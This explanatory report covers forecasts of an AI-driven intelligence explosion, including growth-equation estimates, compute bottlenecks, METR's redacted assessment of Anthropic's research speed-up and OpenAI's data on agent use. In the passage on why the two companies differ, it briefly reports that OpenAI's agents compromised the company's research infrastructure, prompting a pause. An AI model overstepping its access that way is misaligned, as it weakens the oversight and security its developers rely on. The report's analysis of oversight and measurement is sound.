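The software level measures how much AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and the constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much adding researchers helps. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers makes progress twice as fast. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower, and at λ = 0.5 doubling their number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, each doubling of the software level halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

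As long as people do the research, steady growth takes more and more researchers to offset the increasing difficulty. In the equation, growth is steady when software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research input. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If software doubles every year while research input doubles every two years, r is 2. Most estimates of r come from comparing these two growth rates.

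Once AI does all the research, the size of the workforce depends on the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, so research input is proportional to the software level. Substituting this into the equation gives:

growth rate of software = constant × (software level)^(λ − β)

The threshold for r is 1 because growth gets faster as the software improves only if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being above 1.

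When λ = 1, β equals 1/r, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. The table applies this formula, assuming the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 1 | 1 | 3 months | 2.5 years |
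| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 6 years |

Ten doublings improve the software about a thousandfold. This would take a year and a half with an r of 1.2 and six years with an r of 0.8, yet the difference between those two values would be hard to measure.

The table leaves out a jump in speed that could come at the start, when a company replaces a few thousand human researchers with the equivalent of millions. Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guesses that it might double every month or two after the jump. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. So a company could still get years of progress in months if r is below 1, even though the acceleration would not sustain itself.

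In this model, the number of AIs grows but their intelligence does not. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI's research could also make it smarter. To include that effect, forecasters must estimate how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability, but admit this is questionable. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, the equation undervalues gains in intelligence.

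### Estimates of r

Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. The most relevant estimate, for image recognition, had a median r of 1.4 and a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. In other areas, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle.

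Eth and Davidson then raised these figures to include gains that measures of training efficiency omit. Post-training might as much as double r, and entirely new capabilities might double it again, which took their best guess to between 1 and 4. But they cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data came from years when compute was growing fast, and an explosion driven by software alone would not have that growth. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of this range is 1, the threshold. These adjustments are judgements, and any one of them could change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown or the reverse.

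Chan and colleagues use newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, roughly the current pace, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start after about 17 months.

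However, a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and say the data are too poor to estimate λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio of the two, r, is more reliable. If we keep r the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ = 1 and 44 months with λ = 0.5. The speed of an explosion therefore depends considerably on λ, even when r is fixed.

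Ho and Whitfill have also criticised the data behind the ratio. They measured research input by counting published papers in each subfield, but ideas spread between subfields. The transformer, for example, uses a technique that researchers had developed for computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work. For research output, they had only an average growth rate, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant pace, which is wrong if reasoning models sped up progress.

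They also measured research input by OpenAI's staff numbers and compute from 2022 to 2025, instead of by papers. That input grew slightly faster than software did, which puts r just below 1. This method has the opposite fault, because it leaves out what OpenAI learned from outside researchers. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

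Ho and Whitfill think forecasters have learned most of what they can from such data and should run experiments. One experiment would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many useful improvements they find. Others would test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and separate the gains due to better algorithms from those due to better training data. These experiments would help much more than another estimate from publication counts, but only a handful of companies have enough compute to run them at full scale.

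### Compute as a bottleneck

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a company suddenly had a million times as many researchers but no more computing power, most of them might spend their time waiting for experiments. How much this matters depends on how well researchers can replace extra experiments with more thought, for example by choosing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts or learning more from each result.

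Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants to do the same amount of research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. A high σ means that each can easily replace the other. The usual formula, with equal weight on each, is:

research = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

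At σ = 1, this becomes the square root of the product of compute and labour. The next table shows how much more research a company would do with a million times the labour and the same compute.

| σ | Increase in research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 2 | About 250,000 times |

If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires r to be above 1, regardless of compute. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be higher, because labour supplies only part of the research input. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two thirds of it, which would raise the threshold from 1 to 3, well above all their central estimates of r. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research however many AIs take part. An explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider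 that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 company-years of data on wages, staff, compute and compute prices from 2014 to 2024, and looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that compute is no obstacle. Their second gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

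The result reverses because the two models define the price of an experiment differently. The first uses the price of an operation. That price fell steeply relative to wages, and companies responded by using far more operations per employee, as expected if compute can replace labour. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. If operations become ten times cheaper while the largest run becomes a thousand times bigger, a full-scale experiment costs a hundred times more. On this measure, the price of experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they couldn't replace them with more staff.

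Better methods would not help in the second model, because a company would also use them in its largest runs. A full-scale experiment would therefore still take up the same share of its computers.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of full-scale experiments a company can run, which the second model depends on, and may account for much of the near-zero result. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong. The first result is also fragile. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold.

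It is unclear whether researchers can rely on small experiments. Forethought points out that OpenAI accurately predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But researchers also need to know which of several new methods will work best, and the method that does best in small tests may not do best at full scale. Some kinds of research, such as improving prompts or building better tools for an existing model, need little compute.

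A one-time improvement in learning from small experiments wouldn't remove the bottleneck. If tests at a thousandth of full size were always reliable, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments, but with fixed compute that number would then stop growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore find that a fixed advantage of this kind leaves the conditions for an explosion unchanged. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep finding ways to learn from smaller experiments.

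### Scale-dependent methods and tasks AI can't do

Fixed hardware could slow progress even if a company could run as many experiments as it liked. Some methods, like the transformer, bring large gains only in large training runs. As compute grew, researchers kept reaching new scales, where they could make the easiest improvements first. With fixed hardware, they would have to keep looking for improvements at a scale that others had already searched. Chan and colleagues accept that this biases the existing estimates of r upwards, although those estimates also omit most post-training gains, which biases them downwards.

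In practice, companies would keep buying chips during an intelligence explosion, so Forethought thinks one is more likely than its fixed-hardware analysis implies. The extra compute would help most if the acceleration lasted for years.

AI may also be unable to do some of the work, and the tasks left to people would then limit the speed-up, as in Davidson's takeoff model. Chan and colleagues cite a newer model by Davidson and three economists (2026) in which progress can explode despite such tasks if automation advances fast enough in both software and hardware research. Nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate or how much they would slow the rest.

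Training data is less of a problem for AI research than for many other subjects, since an AI can change a model, test it and learn from the result. In biology, it might have to wait for laboratory experiments. An intelligence explosion could therefore produce AI that is extraordinarily good at AI research but much less capable in other fields, at least at first.

### How long one turn of the loop takes

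A better design can't help with the next round of research until someone has trained it, which can take months. Forethought expects this to delay an explosion but not prevent it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a more capable model. It could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

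The growth equation leaves out such delays because it treats software as improving continuously. Ord instead divides progress into turns of the loop and calls the length of each turn the generation time. If every turn takes three months, there are eight turns in two years, and eight finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. Progress can still be faster than exponential if each turn multiplies capability by more than the last.

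Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if infinitely many turns of the loop fit into a finite time. In Yudkowsky's speed explosion they do, because each turn takes half as long as the last. Turns of a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on also keep getting shorter, but their total length grows without limit. Ord proves that, in his model, how quickly the turns shorten matters far more than how much each one achieves. Even small, diminishing improvements can make capability infinite in a finite time if the turns shorten fast enough and the improvements add up without limit.

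Ord's result is useful for predicting how an acceleration would end. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Progress would accelerate while AI shortened the generations, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once they could get no shorter, and level off as AI approached a limit on its abilities. If each generation doubles capability and AI shortens the generation time from six months to two weeks, capability doubles 26 times a year instead of twice, so every year brings 13 years of progress at the old rate. That would be an intelligence explosion by most definitions, even though the growth rate had stopped rising.

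Ord also shows how little a short run of measurements can prove. If some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, it is growing faster than exponentially. But if the monthly rate keeps rising by ten points, the measure never becomes infinite. What happens in the long run depends on the whole future course of the loop, including how short it can get, and nobody can read that off a few months of data. Ord still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence of an explosion, and he suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times. (He uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β. The threshold is still 1, but his values are not directly comparable with the estimates above.)

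### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all the research. People still do much of it, which makes the loop weaker. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models the loop as a chain of effects and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities along it. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in the quantity before it.

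Suppose, using invented figures, that a 1% improvement in software adds 0.5% to effective research labour, because people do the other half of the work. Suppose also that 1% more labour adds 0.6% to total research, because compute is limited, and that r is 1.4. Progress keeps accelerating by itself only if the product of these three figures is above 1, and here it is 0.5 × 0.6 × 1.4 = 0.42. Full automation might raise the first figure to 1 and the product to 0.84, which is still too low. If compute also mattered less and the second figure were 0.8, the product would be 1.12 and progress would accelerate.

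Cunningham and colleagues estimate roughly, from existing data, that the loops are not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. This counts against an explosion having already begun by September 2026. It is much weaker evidence about what will happen after full automation, because automating more of the work strengthens the loops.

Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, think newer systems are probably approaching the necessary strength. They also think diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion, but they find the evidence on compute mixed and have no direct evidence on delays such as training time. They warn that economists have tested the growth equation only where growth was a few per cent a year. An explosion would involve far faster growth, and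 the equation may fail at those rates because some problems have to be solved one after another. They conclude only that an explosion is possible on the existing evidence.

More evidence may not settle the disagreement. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) reports on a workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most of those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards highly automated research or slower progress that would level off much sooner. The two groups made different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same observation could fit both views. For example, if AI starts writing nearly all of a company's code, someone who thinks engineering limits progress will take this as a sign that the loop is starting, while someone who thinks large experiments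 limit it will expect the code to be ready sooner and the wait for computers to be longer.

In November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Davidson (2026) tests his own assumptions against this estimate in *Updates from METR report*. He argues that it makes an explosion after automation more likely, whereas many people took it only as a reason to expect automation sooner, and he considers separately how it affects each of three stages of the loop.

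In the first stage, more capable AI supplies more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than he had believed, because effective labour grew a lot while AI's score on the capabilities index rose by only about two years' worth of progress.

In the second stage, more labour produces more research, but compute could be a bottleneck. Anthropic's progress sped up even though its training compute did not grow any faster. This is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps unless compute grows faster, and so against a σ close to zero. But Davidson had already found a more moderate view more plausible, in which compute limits progress to several times its present speed, and a doubling is too small to test that view. The result also doesn't show how much progress depends on methods that work only at new scales, because Anthropic's training runs were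 still growing. Davidson therefore changed his mind only slightly about this stage.

In the third stage, more research produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks this link is a bit stronger than he had believed, because some of the recent speed-up probably came from progress being easier to make. Anyone who accepts that progress sped up but doubts that AI caused it should raise their estimate of this link by more than he did, unless hiring or compute for experiments also grew faster.

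Davidson counts all this as definite evidence for accelerating progress but thinks the outcome "could still go either way", and he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project seems to be. His main remaining doubt is about compute. It may be hard to resolve in advance, because if compute limits research to five times today's pace, a company could speed up its research three- or fourfold without discovering the limit.

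## Measurements from inside AI companies

Davidson was reacting to data that AI companies normally keep private. Outsiders can test a finished model, but they can't see how much its developers relied on AI to build it, or how good the unreleased models are. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI reported figures on its own research, and Anthropic let METR examine its records. METR published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Anthropic had the right to redact before publication.

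### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

The team interviewed about 15 employees. According to thezvi, it also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in many areas, records of algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, lines of code and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

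METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgement to most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant and made few contributions entirely on its own. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

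### How firm is the doubling?

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the year from October 2025, Anthropic's models gained points on it 1.9 times as fast as before.

| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
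| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it assumes one way of analysing the scores. When METR varied the analysis, the lowest result was 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low. If so, part of its apparent speed-up is a correction, and 1.4 is probably nearer the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make Anthropic's own scores a better guide to real progress.

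With only a year of data, a single jump at Mythos could also explain two years of progress in one year. The unreleased models fit that explanation much less well than the public ones. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, because METR included data from newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

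METR acknowledges that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in broader abilities. The earlier rate may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The best models now solve most tasks in many of Anthropic's benchmarks, so fewer tasks can distinguish one new model from the next.

### Compute and the share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was still growing, but it was also growing before October 2025, so the earlier rate of progress already reflects its steady growth. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started growing faster.

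A rough calculation shows why faster growth in compute is one of the easier causes to rule out. If compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending on it has, and methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Progress at twice that pace would mean 144-fold growth a year (12 × 12). If methods still improved only threefold, compute would have to grow 48-fold. Even a pace 1.4 times as fast would require compute to grow about elevenfold. METR had Anthropic's own figures for training compute and could hardly have missed 48-fold growth.

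A company can speed up research by giving its staff more chips for experiments, even if its main training runs grow no faster than before. It can also hire more people, or happen to find an idea that makes the next few improvements easier to find.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR adds that other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate, since 80% of the increase is 0.8. At the ends of METR's range, the same share gives 1.24 and 2.6. These figures describe the acceleration due to AI, which matters most for an intelligence explosion, but they are less certain than the overall pace because the 80% is itself a guess.

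### What readers cannot check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR lists what it had to leave out, including key intermediate measures, its estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration are also missing. (Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the full version.)

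Readers therefore have some evidence that Anthropic's models have been improving faster, but very little evidence about why. They also can't check METR's finding that no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data seems likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

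Full publication would still have left questions open. METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that a description of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and help other companies go faster. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the details of a new training method, but it is less convincing for a figure such as how much of the acceleration came from hiring, which would hardly help a competitor.

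METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. It also disclosed that criticising the redactions could cost it future access to companies. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. In METR's favour, thezvi notes that the team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the result.

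### Anthropic's own estimates

Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that a private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration.

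In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The Haiku 5.5 card's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 are both higher, but the three estimates don't establish a rapid acceleration over those few weeks, because they include different models and 1.5 was only a lower bound.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because a doubling is one of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models. By Cotra's account, Anthropic crosses the threshold when its overall rate of progress is, or is about to be, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs. Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

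METR's figure does not quite answer that question, because it compares the past year with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic had an earlier stretch of faster progress, its current rate could be twice METR's baseline but less than twice the policy's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is therefore cautious. It agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

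McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stood relative to the policy.

In September, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which rates how far Claude handles each part of the company's AI research and development. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so the score would be too high if they overestimated Claude's contribution.

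A straight line through the two figures reaches half of the work in February 2027 and all of it about a year later. Thezvi quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to fully automated by that year's end. The last quarter of the work will probably be harder to hand over than the first, since a company has every reason to automate the easiest tasks first, and a straight line doesn't account for that difference.

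The index also cannot be converted directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the tasks while taking up almost none of people's time, and people moved to the rest, they could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude's help with tasks that people still lead adds to this gain, and the time its supervisors spend checking its work reduces it.

### Code, productivity and progress

Three figures for Anthropic differ widely, but they measure different things and could all be roughly right. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day as they used to. In October, staff who used its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimates that the overall speed-up is twofold.

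Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls its eightfold figure for lines of code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Even if the code is just as good, the gain is less than eightfold because engineers also do other work. Suppose an engineer spends half her time writing code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. The same work now takes her 56% as long (0.5 + 0.5/8), so she is about 1.8 times as productive.

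Cotra works backward from METR's doubling of progress to the productivity increase it would require. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, which researchers don't speed up, and partly from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. For the total to double from two units to four while training compute still contributes one, methods have to contribute three, so they must improve three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because METR's result is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it.

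Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that compute for experiments has grown no faster than before, so research output rises with the square root of labour. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, AI must then have multiplied labour by four to nine. She raises this to about ten because researchers have used up many of the easier ideas during the months of faster progress. The result is very sensitive to the weight given to experiments. If they supply two thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, labour must grow with the cube of the speedup instead of the square, and the range of four to nine becomes eight to 27.

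By the same steps, a large gain in coding productivity might speed up overall progress only a little. The engineer who is 1.8 times as productive makes methods improve about 1.3 times as fast (the square root of 1.8), and overall progress is only about 1.2 times as fast once the contribution of larger training runs is included. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a similar speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi.

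Cotra finds it striking that her tenfold estimate is so close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but neither number is reliable. The staff figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack. METR called it very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain differs from the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys for the small sample, the coarse questions and the way those questions were framed. Its earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

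Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a stricter definition of a fourfold productivity gain. Under this definition, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. The post considers a gain of that size very unlikely. On Cotra's assumptions, a fourfold gain would make methods improve twice as fast and overall progress 1.5 times as fast. If the actual gain is smaller, the same assumptions imply that AI has sped up overall progress by less than 1.5 times, which is within METR's range but below its central estimate.

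The staff polls are more useful for comparisons over time. The twelvefold figure is double what staff reported a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. If staff exaggerate about as much each time, the doubling could be fairly accurate even though the level is wrong. But the respondents may have changed, and staff excited about a new model may exaggerate more than they did about the last one.

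### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's September report mostly covers how its researchers use AI agents. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used them only modestly. By mid-August, that researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day a person worked. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

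Running time is a poor measure of labour, because an agent can run all night and produce nothing useful. If an agent did a third as much useful work in a day as a researcher, the agents would have about doubled OpenAI's research labour. On Cotra's assumptions, this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. If an agent did as much as a researcher, the agents would have quadrupled labour and made progress 1.5 times as fast. Ten agents working in parallel also achieve less than one researcher working ten times as fast, because some steps have to wait for others.

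OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since records began in January 2025. That number had risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that it also had much more compute than in 2025, which would let people run more experiments even without agents.

Some of the smaller observations are more persuasive because nobody was trying to produce them. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failed experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, and as far as OpenAI knows, people had not moved to another channel run by humans. Colleagues say agents are very good at finding faults in the company's research infrastructure, so these declines probably reflect real time savings.

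Agents were least involved in deciding what to do. OpenAI sorted their output into six phases of research. Output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. That share understates the importance of planning, since a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence and the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But OpenAI says people still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide when to scale up a system.

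Over six months, a person also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful attempts at tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI nevertheless announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how often a person may step in, so a system can meet it and still save its supervisor little time.

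The success rates OpenAI published on 18 November for tasks of two to eight hours had at least doubled since March, but the tasks its staff delegate may also have changed. This could bias the comparison in either direction, because researchers who trust the agents more may give them harder tasks, while those who have learned what the agents can't do may stop asking for it. An AI system also judges whether each attempt succeeded, and in the September analysis OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. If failures are harder to recognise than successes, that makes the success rates too high.

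### Why the two companies' results differ

OpenAI's models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal index, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI finds for the frontier as a whole. If we treat 14 as the old rate, OpenAI's progress has become only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic's figure is 1.9. Some of the gap between 1.2 and 1.9 probably comes from how the figures were constructed.

The two comparisons start from different baselines. METR's begins in March 2024, more than six months before the period covered by Epoch's figure of 14. That period starts in late 2024, when reasoning models had already sped up progress. As an invented example, suppose a company gained 8 points a year for the first six months of METR's baseline and 14 a year for the remaining 13 months. Its average would be about 12, and a later rate of 16.4 would count as an acceleration of 1.35. So METR's choice of dates could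 make OpenAI's result look much like the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, but far from 1.9.

Epoch's figure also tracks the best model from any company. If Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2024 and has since caught up, it must have improved faster than the frontier did, even if the frontier never accelerated. Catching up is easier than leading because a company can learn from what others have already done. This speed-up would end once Anthropic was in front.

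Counting unreleased models raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, so two companies could get noticeably different results just because they count different internal models. Anthropic and the other company also use different versions of the index.

Anthropic's research may also actually have sped up more than OpenAI's. In the summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause took up only about 3% of the period since August 2025, so it explains very little of the difference. The restrictions that followed may have slowed research more. In the week after OpenAI limited its Astra models to more secure systems, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on them fell by 59%. Researchers quickly moved most of the freed chips to other models, which offset about 85%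 of the drop.

This is also some evidence that compute holds research back. If OpenAI's researchers had been short of ideas or working hours, many of the chips might have sat idle for a while. Instead, other work seems to have been waiting for the chips. A company with plenty of agents and a long queue for chips would gain less from better agents than one with chips to spare.

### Is the loop too weak?

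In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, Naam argued that AI was not about to set off an intelligence explosion, because it could automate only short parts of research and diminishing returns would reduce any speed-up.

METR's findings answer the first part fairly well. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant, so the speed-up seems to have come largely from the kind of limited help that Naam described. Short tasks add up if there are enough of them and people can check the results quickly. OpenAI's November figures also show that agents are getting better at longer tasks, although they still fail most tasks that take a person more than half a day.

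Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. Because ideas get harder to find, a company can't sustain a faster pace by raising its research input once. If research input used to double every year, it must now double every four months for methods to keep improving three times as fast. Anthropic can't hire people that quickly, so AI's contribution must keep growing even to sustain twice the earlier pace. Cotra expects it to grow much more than this requires, and says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

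Part of the gain in 2026 may be impossible to repeat, because OpenAI's median researcher went from using agents a little to using them every day, and that change can happen only once. If most of the recent speed-up came from people adopting existing tools, further gains will shrink as adoption is completed, but if it came from better models, the next model should bring another gain. Anthropic's staff estimates doubled within a few months, which points to better models, but they come from the same Slack polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

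Even if METR's estimate is entirely correct, Naam could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain an explosion. A twofold speed-up means two years of progress in one year, which is well short of years of progress in months. But it is more than he or most forecasters had expected from AI assistants by 2026, and several of them moved their dates earlier because of it. The next year of data should be more informative. If Anthropic's pace rose to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in compute, diminishing returns would not yet be strong enough to hold it back. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, AI would still be contributing more each month, but only enough to offset the growing difficulty of the research.

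## Tests of whether AI can do AI research

The companies' records describe people and AI working together, so they can't show how far AI would get alone. Researchers can test this more directly by giving an AI agent a task and deciding beforehand how to judge the result. In 2026, agents beat experienced researchers in some of these tests and failed badly in others.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

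In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings or have learned them in training. The people who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

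Some developers have instead sent AI-written papers to conferences for blind review, but a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Conference decisions are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

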